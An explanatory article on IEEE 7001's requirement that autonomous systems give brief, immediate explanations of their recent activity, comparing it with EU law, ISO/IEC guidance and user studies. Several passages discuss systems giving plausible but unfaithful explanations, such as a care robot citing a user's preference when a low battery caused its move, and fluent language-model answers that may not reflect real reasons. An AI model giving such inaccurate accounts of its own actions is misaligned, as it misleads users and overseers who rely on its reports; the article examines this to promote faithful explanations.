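# On-demand explanations of what an autonomous system has just done: the requirement, its implementation and its testing

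## What the requirement says and where it came from

An on-demand explanation is an account of an autonomous system's recent activity, given when a user asks for it. The usual example is a care robot in the home of an elderly woman who feels unsure about robots. Suppose the robot turns away from her chair and drives into the kitchen. She asks, "Robot, why did you just do that?", and it answers in a sentence or two of ordinary speech. A talk abstract from Aarhus University pairs this question with "Robot, what would you do if I fell down?" and explains that both are useful because she can build a mental model of the robot from the answers.

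The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, covers the transparency of autonomous systems in its standard IEEE 7001-2021. At level 3 of the standard's scale for users, a system must have a function that gives a "brief and immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity". In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) quote this wording from the August 2021 draft and report that they found no significant change to the relevant passages in the published standard.

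The user must be able to ask for an explanation of what the system did last and get a short answer at once. The requirement doesn't set a word limit or a response time in seconds, and it doesn't define where the most recent activity begins. For the care robot, that could be the turn of the wheels, the trip to the kitchen or an earlier decision to fetch a glass of water. When Schor and colleagues presented the levels to people who design such systems, a hardware engineer raised this point about level 3: "which granularity do you go for?" The wording is loose partly on purpose. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the draft by the working group's chair and twelve co-authors, describes an "umbrella" standard for everything from robot toys to loan recommendation software. The standard defines what kind of transparency a system must offer and leaves the method to the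 designer.

### The levels for users

IEEE 7001 has a separate scale, from 0 to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers together with expert witnesses. Users are non-experts, whether they meet the system once or deal with it every day. The scales are independent, so a robot with an excellent data recorder for accident investigators may still offer its user nothing. Winfield and colleagues printed an abbreviated, robot-only version of the user scale that differs in several places from the later text.

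| Level | 2021 table for robots, from Winfield and colleagues | Later wording, from Schor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | "barely or no transparency" |
| 1 | A user manual on the robot's behaviour in different circumstances | "accessible information including scenarios and general principles of operation" |
| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | "interactive training material" |
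| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the previous action in displayed or spoken text | A function for a "brief and immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity" |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | A function for a "brief and immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation" |
| 5 | Not defined | "continuous explanation of the behaviour, which adapts to the user's needs and context" |

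Some of the changes follow from the wider scope. A credit-scoring program has no previous movement to explain, but it does have recent activity, and it need not speak or have its own screen. The words "brief and immediate" matter more to a builder, because a robot that displayed three pages of text after several minutes of computation would satisfy the table for robots but not the later wording.

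Level 5, which was empty in the earlier table, now requires the system to explain itself continuously, without waiting for a question, and to fit the explanation to the person. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) quote it in slightly different words, with the explanation adapting to the user's "information needs and context". The revision made level 4 less clear. The earlier wording, "What would you do if", plainly concerns a situation that has not occurred, but the new wording, "in a given situation", could also cover a real one from last week. Winikoff and colleagues read level 4 as the ability to answer hypothetical questions, which agrees with the earlier table and is the sensible reading.

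The user levels in the table for robots are not cumulative. A designer may supply the interactive guide of level 2 instead of the manual of level 1, or supply both. So a claim of level 3 means only that the robot has a working "why" function; it may have no manual. In the scale for accident investigators, by contrast, each level includes the ones below it.

### One past action, the system in general, and situations that have not occurred

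The user levels require different kinds of explanation. Researchers call an explanation local if it concerns one run of the system, and global if it describes how the system works in general. Global explanations are broader and, as Winikoff and colleagues point out, necessarily less detailed. Levels 1 and 2 require global explanations, and level 3 requires a local one. Level 4 adds what-if questions, which concern neither the system's general principles nor anything it has done.

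Winikoff and colleagues reprint an example from earlier work that shows the difference between general and local explanations. A software assistant explains why it bought its user a bus ticket: there was no bicycle, there was money, the bus gets the user home faster than walking, a passenger needs a ticket, and the assistant had the goal of letting the user catch the bus. Part of this is general and could appear in a manual, such as the assistant's preference for the quickest way home. The missing bicycle and the available money are facts about that particular occasion. A user who knows only the general rule cannot tell which facts the assistant relied on, and if it wrongly believed that the bicycle was gone, only the local explanation would reveal the mistake.

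Local explanations have the opposite weakness, because a listener can easily take the reason for one decision as a rule for all of them. Winikoff and colleagues describe a loan decision in which the applicant's salary was the key factor only while certain other factors stayed within a range. They recommend that an explanation state how far it generalises. They also report interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that people in various roles needed both local and general explanations, and that general accounts that refer to particular cases were desirable. Microsoft's design guidance page *G11-A Local explanations* recommends local explanations only when the user needs to understand a particular decision or when policy or regulation requires them.

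The three kinds also need different mechanisms. The manufacturer can write a general account before selling the first unit. To explain a past action reliably, the system needs access to what happened, most simply through a trace, which is a time-ordered record of what it perceived, decided and did. There is no trace for a what-if question, so the system has to run its decision process, or a good model of it, on hypothetical circumstances. A robot may therefore answer "why" questions reliably but be unable to answer "what if" questions, or the reverse.

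People also ask questions that fall outside the user levels. A contrastive question has the form "why did you do X instead of Y?", where Y is called the foil. Winikoff and colleagues list it among the question types missing from IEEE 7001. The gap is larger than it looks because people often leave the foil unspoken. The woman who asks why the robot went to the kitchen may want to know why it didn't stay with her, or why it didn't go to the bedroom instead. One answer rarely covers both questions, and a designer can't tell from the wording of level 3 which one to answer.

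### What counts as transparent, and the demand for honesty

Winfield and colleagues cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73. They note, however, that each set gives its own vague definition of the term. The working group needed definitions precise enough to support a yes-or-no test.

The standard defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself in response to input data or a stimulus, with a degree of human oversight that varies with its autonomy. This definition covers chatbots and medical diagnosis software as well as vehicles.

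Transparency is the transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form that are meaningful to the recipient. The 2021 paper uses the word "honest", while the draft of August 2021 uses "truthful" and warns against information that is "technically true" but framed misleadingly. Winfield and colleagues report the definition of explainability as the extent to which non-experts have access to a system's internal state and decision-making processes. Because explainability is part of transparency, every explanation a user receives must also be honest.

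These definitions rule out some true answers from the care robot, as well as false ones. Suppose the robot drove to the kitchen because its battery was low and the charger is there, but when the user asks why, it answers, "You like me to keep the kitchen tidy." Even if she does like that, the answer does not explain the trip, because her preference did not cause it. An explanation that names the actual cause of the behaviour is called faithful, and the standard's definition of transparency requires a faithful answer.

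Even people who helped develop the idea disagree about how far a short answer can meet that demand. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), a position paper that Winfield co-wrote, considers systems that weigh as many as a million features of a situation. It argues that any explanation fit for a human reader will mention only the few most important features, and so must be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie". That conclusion is too strong, because leaving out minor causes is not lying, and the standard's definition allows for simplification when it calls for a level of abstraction that suits the listener. But the difficulty is real for systems in which no small set of factors accounts for most of the decision. The working group faced this difficulty too when it discussed whether a bare log might be preferable to an explanation, since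 an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce bias or error.

The definition of transparency requires honesty, but the wording of level 3 does not repeat this requirement. Winikoff and colleagues make a closely related criticism. In the standard's worked example of a medical diagnosis system, clinicians must be able to ask "why?" and "what if?", but the assessment does not cover how the system derives its answers or how anyone could know that they match the real reasons. A builder who reads only the table of levels could conclude that any quick, readable answer is enough.

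### From a button to a standard

The idea took shape in two places at about the same time, with some of the same people involved in both. In 2016 the IEEE's standards arm began a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, which led to a series of reports called *Ethically Aligned Design*. More than 700 experts contributed, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. One of the reports' eight general principles is transparency, under which the basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable". According to its record of the standard (IEEE, 2022), the IEEE set up the working group in direct response to a recommendation in the part on transparency. It approved the project on 7 December 2016.

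The requirement's other source was a week-long seminar of philosophers and engineers at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, which produced the position paper by Charisi and colleagues. They proposed that assisted living systems should have a "Why did you do that?" button that makes the robot explain, perhaps in synthesised speech, why it carried out its previous action. They called this software an "explanation module" and expected it to be fairly easy to build for a system with a fixed set of responses, but thought it could be hard for a system that learns its ethics. In either case, they wrote, the module and its interface would need very careful design to suit a non-technical user.

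Some experimental robots choose an action by first simulating its consequences internally. In the same paper, Charisi and colleagues argued that a user with access to that simulation could also ask "What would you do?" and watch the robot's simulated behaviour in various scenarios on a laptop or tablet.

These two proposals correspond to levels 3 and 4 of the 2021 table, down to the phrase "previous action". Louise Dennis and Alan Winfield co-wrote both papers. The position paper is dated November 2017, eleven months after IEEE approved the project, so the standard's origin can't simply be traced to the button. The working group's project description, which StandICT.eu's *IEEE* page reproduces, already contains the question "why did you just do that?" It says the user should be able to ask this if the robot does "anything unexpected". Level 3 drops this condition, so the function must also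 explain routine behaviour.

### Why the levels went beyond the practice of 2021

The working group had to decide whether the scales should describe good existing systems or push designers to go beyond them. An early account of the project, Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2 transparency*, had described a range from minimum levels up to the highest achievable. The IEEE series on ethical concerns, to which 7001 belongs, already went well beyond the scope of traditional standards, and Winfield and colleagues report that the group decided 7001 should likewise challenge and extend current practice. The group also expected AI to advance quickly and wanted the standard to allow for the near term and, to some extent, the medium term. It did not consider artificial general intelligence or machine consciousness.

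Level 1 requires only what a well-designed system of the time would have or could easily get, such as a manual. Each level from 2 upwards is more demanding, and some depended on research still under way. For users, the group judged an interactive guide perfectly feasible but considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics.

As Winfield and colleagues acknowledge, a drawback of this choice is that parts of the standard require techniques that nobody could readily apply when the group wrote it. The standard, as Schor and colleagues quote it, calls all levels "technically feasible". The two statements are compatible if "feasible" means possible in principle, but a manufacturer who had to deliver a level 3 function in 2022 would have needed techniques that were ready to use.

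Since then, language models have made it easy to produce a fluent answer to "why did you do that?", which used to be a large part of the problem. When Winikoff and colleagues used ChatGPT as a travel adviser and asked it to justify its recommendations, they expected poor results but found that it handled a range of question types quite well. However, they found no information on any measures to make those answers reflect the actual reasons, and concluded that nobody could rely on them. Level 3 is no longer ahead of its time in terms of speed and readability, but many systems still cannot show that their explanations meet the definition of transparency.

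### The state of the standard in late 2026

IEEE's board approved the standard on 8 December 2021, and IEEE published it on 4 March 2022. IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active and offers the PDF free through its GET programme. A sales listing from IEEE (2021) showed no amendments or corrections in June 2026. A catalogue entry for IEEE's 54-page *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021) still marked it as the latest edition that August, so the 2021 text remains the version to implement.

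No successor appears to be in preparation. Winfield and colleagues had hoped for more precise offshoots, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, for fields such as autonomous vehicles and healthcare. These could have defined "brief" and "recent" more exactly. IEEE lists no active project for the working group. Under IEEE's rules, a standard becomes inactive after ten years without a revision process, so the present wording can remain active without one until about the end of 2031.

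## What laws and other standards ask for

IEEE 7001 is voluntary, so a manufacturer can ignore level 3 unless a law or a contract demands something similar. As of December 2026, none of the main EU laws on AI, personal data and machinery requires a system to explain its latest action as soon as a user asks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but the organisation responsible normally has a month to give it. The AI Act contains a similar right for decisions made with high-risk AI, but because of recent amendments it will cover little until December 2027. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require some machines to communicate what they are about to do and why. Beyond legislation, Microsoft has a design guideline that resembles level 3, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC offer general guidance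 on explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025).

| Rule | Who may ask | What the explanation covers | How soon | Who must answer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001, level 3 for users | The user | The most recent activity | Immediately | The system | Voluntary |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person whom an automated decision affects | How the decision used her data | One month, or up to three for complex requests | The organisation that controls the data | Binding |
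| AI Act, Article 13 | No request needed; information goes to deployers | How to interpret and use the system's output | With the product | The provider | Binding from 2 December 2027 at the earliest |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No right to ask; covers human overseers | What they need to monitor and override the system | While the system is in use | Nobody; a duty about design | Binding from 2 December 2027 at the earliest |
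| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision harms | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | No deadline | The deployer | Nominally binding since 2 August 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.6(g) | No request needed; information goes to operators | Planned actions | Before the action | The machine | Binding from 20 January 2027 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Depends on the organisation | Depends on the audience's purpose | No deadline | Depends on the organisation | Voluntary |
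| Microsoft guideline | The user | Why the system behaved as it did | No deadline | The product | Voluntary |

### Data protection law: an explanation within a month

The GDPR gives people a right to see the personal data that organisations hold about them. If an organisation makes an automated decision about someone with legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long debated whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-203/22 that it did.

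The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had reason to suspect a mistake but no way to find it. An Austrian court held that the agency had not given her the information the GDPR requires. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what information the agency had to supply.

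The Court of Justice of the EU answered that the organisation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025, the Court's press release on the judgment). The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation, since a plausible reason for refusing credit would not satisfy them if the system had relied on something else. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The phone customer might learn, for example, whether a longer record of paid bills would have got her the contract.

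Disclosing the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* explains that a detailed list of every step in the decision is not enough either. An organisation therefore can't meet the duty by handing over a raw trace. If it wants to protect a trade secret, it must submit the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

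The organisation must respond to an access request without undue delay and within one month, according to the EDPB's *Right of access* (2025), a summary from the board of EU data protection authorities. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long does an organisation have to respond to my access request?* explains that the organisation can take up to two further months if, for example, the request is complex. This may be soon enough for someone who wants to contest a refusal of credit, but not for someone who must decide within seconds whether to stop a robot.

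The woman whose care robot has driven into the kitchen probably has no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), because the trip has no legal or similarly serious effect on her. She could still ask the organisation that controls the robot's trace for the personal data in it, such as records of her movements. She might then be able to work out the reason for the trip, but a month after it happened.

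The GDPR may change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on a proposal to amend it and other digital laws (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day that negotiations with the European Parliament would follow (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing right applies until the two institutions adopt a new text.

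### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The relevant provisions cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

Article 13 covers the provider's duties to the deployer. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions on matters such as accuracy, known risks and how to read the logs. These must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system lacks this ability does not clearly have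 to add it. Article 13 mostly requires general documentation, much like the manual at level 1 of the IEEE scale for users.

Article 14 covers the people whom a deployer assigns to oversee a system while it is running. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and halt the system with a stop button or similar means. An overseer can hardly decide well whether to override a system without some idea of why it is acting as it is, so an on-demand explanation would be a sensible way to comply. But the article mentions interpretation tools only as an example, and it gives the overseer no right to an explanation.

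Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with an exception for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. Where another EU law already provides such a right, that law applies instead.

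A recital reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 86* describes the decisions covered as "based mainly upon" the system's output. Article 86 can therefore cover decisions that a person made with the help of AI, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions concern those made solely by automated means. The deployer gives the explanation, and Article 86 sets no deadline for it. For example, a rejected job applicant might receive a letter explaining that a program ranked her below the interview cut-off, mainly because she lacked a qualification.

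In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under EU product laws. The amendments did not move Article 86, which is in a different chapter and still applies from 2 August 2026, the date given in a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025). But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed, so on the most natural reading nobody can rely on the right before December 2027.

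Under the amended transitional rules, the Act applies to operators (including deployers) of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A company that keeps using an unchanged recruitment program from early 2027 may therefore owe rejected applicants no explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

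These rules give little to the owner of a household robot. Under the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, someone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer, so the provider does not owe her the information in Article 13. Article 86 does not help her either, because she is not subject to a deployer's decision when her own robot drives to the kitchen. If a care agency supplied the robot, the agency would be a deployer, but a trip to the kitchen would still not be the kind of decision that Article 86 covers.

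A person whose own software agent buys the wrong ticket is in much the same position. The Digital Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the types of system an assessment body is competent to check, but the code creates no duty to explain an agent's actions to its user. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, protects people who deal directly with such systems. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must design the systems so that people know they are interacting with AI. This requirement doesn't cover the reasons for what the AI does.

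### Machines that announce what they will do

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 requires certain machines to communicate their reasons. The requirement is in the part on ergonomics, which aims to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It covers machines with "self-evolving" behaviour or logic that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why", according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to cegate's *The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). Until then, manufacturers work under the older Machinery Directive.

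Among the EU rules compared here, only this one requires the machine itself to communicate a reason, but its scope is narrow. Operators are people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. The woman who gives commands to her care robot is presumably an operator, but a visitor standing in its path is not. The requirement does not cover a robot that follows only rules fixed by its programmers. Where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective in full, the manufacturer need only come as close as possible.

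Announcing a planned action is different from explaining a past one. If the robot announces, "I'm going to the kitchen to fetch you some water," the woman can move her feet out of the way or tell it not to bother, without having to ask anything. Once the trip is over, she can no longer prevent it. She asks why because something surprised her and she wants to know whether to worry, or whether to stop the robot next time.

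The two also require different information. An announcement requires the machine's current plan and the goal behind it, while an explanation of a past action requires the trace, which may differ from the plan. Suppose the robot announces that it will fetch water, detects a spill in the hall and turns back. The announcement was true when the robot made it, but it doesn't explain why the robot returned without water. A manufacturer that stored every announcement and repeated it when the user asked "why?" could explain actions that went to plan, but not sudden stops and changes of course, which users are probably most likely to ask about.

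The Machinery Regulation also requires these machines to be able to record data on safety-related decisions by the software that performs safety functions. The data must remain available for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A robot may therefore contain the data needed to explain why it stopped, but the Regulation gives its user no right to that explanation.

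The Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's rules include no duty to answer users immediately, so there is little reason to expect one in the additions.

### Voluntary guidance

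Microsoft's guideline that designers should give the user access to "an explanation of why the AI system behaved as it did" is the closest to level 3. Like level 3, it covers past behaviour and is meant to meet users' needs, whether or not they have been harmed. It is unenforceable, and because it does not require the explanation to be brief or immediate, a page of reasons behind a menu could satisfy it.

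ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, is a technical specification on methods for explaining machine-learning models and AI systems. It is meant to help organisations comply with regulatory requirements, whatever terms the regulations use. It considers the aims of many groups, from developers to regulators. Users, for example, may want to know how far to rely on a system or to justify their own actions to others. In one scenario, a doctor considers overruling an automated diagnosis because it is unusual. The specification is only guidance, so it does not give the doctor a right to an explanation.

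ISO/IEC TS 6254 distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, "without assumption on the set of causes that have affected the decision process". An explanation can express either one. The care robot's false answer about the tidy kitchen could therefore count as an explanation under TS 6254 if the user's preference would have been a sufficient reason for the trip, even though IEEE 7001 rules that answer out.

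The specification also accepts that an explanation for an end user may put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is reasonable because a loan applicant benefits most from hearing about the factors she can change, but she could wrongly conclude that those factors decided her application. A buyer whose supplier cites TS 6254 should therefore ask whether the product gives rationales or justifications.

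ISO/IEC 12792, a transparency taxonomy for AI systems, classifies the kinds of information that organisations can disclose about a system. This helps with documentation but does not entitle a user to an explanation of a particular action.

### Whether the duty should be binding

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues for a strong legal right to explanation, mainly because other rights depend on it. A consumer who doesn't know why a lender or insurer turned her down can't detect an error or discrimination, and so can't make effective use of her right to complain. BEUC also expects that having to disclose their criteria would deter companies from using unfair ones. It wants official guidelines that encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. It also wants any deployer that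 refuses an explanation to be required to give its reasons within a short, defined time. If guidelines prove insufficient, BEUC would consider new legislation.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have already used the GDPR in this way, making data access requests to defend their rights. It also describes a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

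These arguments are convincing for decisions about credit or work, where a person needs grounds for a complaint and can wait some weeks for them. They are weaker support for a duty like level 3. The user of a care robot mostly needs to know whether it is working properly now, and she won't find out in time through a right designed for complaints. Even BEUC does not ask for immediate answers about a system's latest action.

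The case against more binding rules rests largely on cost. In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council say that complying with the AI Act has been more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. They concluded that keeping the 2026 date for high-risk systems would risk a significant increase in costs. This is an argument for delay, and they left the right in Article 86 in place. They went further on AI literacy, replacing a duty to ensure that staff have sufficient knowledge with a duty to support its development, partly because of the burden on small firms. A small manufacturer could make a similar case against having to build an explanation function into every product.

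Writing a duty that an inspector could check is also hard. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) finds no universally applicable definition of explainable systems or guide to building them. It cites Walke and colleagues, who concluded that the AI Act's rules are too abstract to yield specific metrics easily. If a law required immediate explanations but set no test of their truth, a manufacturer might comply with fluent but invented ones. Leue and colleagues want formal standards that make correctness part of the definition. They also allow one system to explain another. In their example, a man fails to get coffee from a smart machine and later receives a notification about it in his smart-home app. A law would have to specify whether an explanation from such an app counts, and whether it comes soon enough.

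Immediate explanations can disclose private information. Under the GDPR, an organisation may give a person information orally only after she has proved her identity by other means. A care robot that answers every "why did you do that?" at once could reveal to a guest that it was bringing the owner's heart medication. Immediate answers could also disclose trade secrets. The Court of Justice left authorities and courts to weigh these case by case, which they can't do in the seconds before a robot has to reply. A law that required immediate answers would need to settle in advance what the system may withhold, and from whom.

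## Deciding whether a system needs the function, and specifying it

No EU law requires level 3, and IEEE 7001 leaves the choice to manufacturers, so they must decide whether to build the function. Under the 2021 draft, a system complied if it reached level 1 for only one of the five groups, and Winfield and colleagues warn that claiming compliance without further detail would be misleading. A buyer learns more from the transparency specification, in which the manufacturer states, before or during design, which levels the system must reach for each group and why.

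### From ethical risks to transparency levels

Winfield and colleagues recommend using an ethical risk assessment to help choose the transparency levels. The British guide BS 8611 sets out a method for such assessments. Assessors look for ways a product could harm people, including psychological harm and loss of privacy, and recommend design changes. Assessors of a fictional robot teddy bear found that a child might believe the bear cared for her, and that her parents might trust it too much. They also found that the bear kept no record of events, so an accident would be almost impossible to investigate. They recommended a data recorder, which corresponds to a transparency level for accident investigators.

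The same paper follows nextVac, a fictional maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and elder care homes. The company first visits such places and talks to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. It then writes a transparency specification and an initial product design. The first set of levels is an informed guess, because the company carries out the ethical risk assessment afterwards, on that design. If the assessment reveals a problem, the company revises its documents and repeats the process.

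For users, nextVac requires levels 1 and 2 (a full manual and an interactive online guide). It decides against levels 3 and 4 because it doesn't expect the robot to need a complex interface. The robot has only a few behaviours, and lights and sounds show which one is under way. For accident investigators, the company wants a log of the robot's high-level decisions but not of the reasons for them, because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. Winfield and colleagues see value in having to justify leaving out a higher level, and a buyer can also dispute the justification if it is written down.

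Lights work well only as long as each signal has one meaning that people can guess. If an amber light means only "stopped", a care home resident can't tell whether the vacuum cleaner is waiting for her to move or has broken down. The company could add a second light for breakdowns, but few residents would remember a code for six different causes. The decision about the log also means that the robot doesn't record its reasons, so nextVac can't simply add a "why" function in a software update if customers later ask for one.

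### Scenarios that call for level 3

According to Schor and colleagues, IEEE 7001 recommends levels 1 to 3 for users in two of its example scenarios, a video website that moderates uploads and a loan company that scores applicants' credit. The medical diagnosis scenario also requires a "why" function, in this case for clinicians. The standard's introduction, which the catalogue site GlobalSpec reproduces, gives a wrong diagnosis and a wrongly rejected loan as examples of the harm that software can do.

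None of these systems needs a more complex interface than the vacuum cleaner's. A loan applicant may see only the word "refused". But a refusal can have several causes that she can't see, and she should respond differently to each. If the company has attributed somebody else's debt to her, she should contest the decision, whereas if her income is too low, she could ask for a smaller loan. A video maker who learns that the website flagged the soundtrack can replace it, and a doctor who learns that a diagnosis was based on another patient's scan can discard it.

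This suggests a practical test. The manufacturer lists the behaviours that users will notice and the possible causes of each, then asks whether a user who knew the cause would act differently. If so, and if the wrong response could do harm, the system needs level 3 or a separate signal for every cause. By this test, the hospital vacuum cleaner is a borderline case.

Level 3 doesn't replace general information given beforehand. One designer Schor and colleagues interviewed said that if video makers had known the website's criteria in advance, they could have made a different video, and that an explanation afterwards would often only frustrate them.

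### A plain record or an interpreted explanation

The IEEE working group recognised that an explanation can introduce errors that a plain record of events would not. But most users can't read such a record. The 2021 tables give each group information it can use. Users get an explanation in words, while accident investigators get a log of sensor readings, commands and motor outputs at level 2, high-level decisions at level 3 and the reasons for them at level 4.

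The difference between a record and an explanation is smaller than it looks. Suppose a care robot records that its battery is at 18 per cent, that it has adopted the goal of charging and that its wheels are turning. The engineer who programmed it to record a "goal" has already interpreted its behaviour. To say "I'm going to charge my battery", the robot has to select from that record and reword it, and either step could introduce a mistake.

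A specification can therefore require the robot both to answer in a sentence and to keep the trace entries from which it built that sentence, so that an expert can compare them if anyone doubts the answer. Leue and colleagues go further and ask that every explanation be deducible from provably correct models of the system and its context. They acknowledge that models of the context always idealise to some extent, so a manufacturer could hardly meet this demand in a busy hospital. A link from each answer to the trace is a weaker guarantee, but a tester can check it.

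### Which questions users would ask

Level 3 doesn't specify which questions the function must accept. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people recruited online. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing chores such as cooking or folding clothes, and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They then wrote questions they would want the robot to be able to answer, and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Half of the participants were women, their ages ranged from 18 to 73, and 33 of them had interacted with a robot before.

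One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 independently and agreed in 79% of cases.

| What the question is about | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 417 | 21.4% |
| What the robot is able to do | 245 | 12.6% |
| How well or how safely it did the task | 209 | 10.7% |
| Why it did something | 190 | 9.8% |
| The state of the home, and people or pets in it | 157 | 8.1% |
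| Times and durations | 126 | 6.5% |
| How the robot knew something | 125 | 6.4% |
| Its beliefs, feelings or tastes | 120 | 6.2% |
| Possible problems and how it would handle them | 118 | 6.1% |
| How it made a decision | 106 | 5.4% |
| What it will do next | 83 | 4.3% |
| Technical details | 52 | 2.7% |

The numbers add up to 1,948, presumably because some questions belong to two categories.

Participants were told to ask questions that would make the robot explain itself, yet only about one in ten asked "why". A function that accepted only "why" questions would leave most of these people without an answer. They more often wanted facts, such as what the robot had put in the salad or whether it had switched off the washing machine. A builder who records a trace to answer "why" questions can use it to answer many of these factual questions with little extra work. Of the "why" questions, 28%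 were explicitly contrastive, so the function should also handle a foil.

Beginners asked for facts more often than others did. Of the questions from the 76 participants with little experience of robots, 23.3% were about details of what the robot did and 9.8% were about the state of the home, compared with 15.7% and 3.1% for the 24 more experienced participants. The experienced participants asked more about possible problems and about how the robot makes decisions. IEEE 7001 defines users as non-experts, so the beginners' questions are the better guide for level 3.

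Participants rated questions about possible problems highest, with an average of 4.01 after adjustment for differences between participants and between scenarios. "Why" questions came second to last at 3.58, just ahead of questions about the robot's beliefs and feelings at 3.53. About two thirds of the questions about possible problems were what-if questions, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing. What-if questions belong to level 4, so a manufacturer could read the ratings as a reason to build level 4 first.

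That would be a hasty conclusion, because the gap is less than half a point and people rated only the questions they had written themselves. More importantly, the videos came from public demonstrations, in which robots mostly succeed, and only a few of the written reports mentioned a failure such as a broken plate. Someone who watches a robot fold a shirt correctly has little reason to ask why it did so. "Why" questions would probably be more common and more important for videos of errors, which Wachowiak and colleagues want to add in future work. They also point out that people may ask different questions once they have lived with a robot.

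### Answering on request or explaining unprompted

An on-demand explanation function is useful only if people ask for explanations, and they may not. In *Self-Explaining Social Robots*, Stange, Hassan and colleagues (2022) left 11 people alone, one at a time, with the humanoid robot Pepper in a laboratory furnished as a living room. Pepper could answer questions about what it was doing and why. The researchers told the participants to find out the reasons for its behaviour and mentioned that they could ask it. *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (Stange and Kopp, 2023), which later summarised the study, reports that people were still hesitant to ask. Yet seven of the 11 said afterwards that they had been irritated when the robot stretched or moved away without notice.

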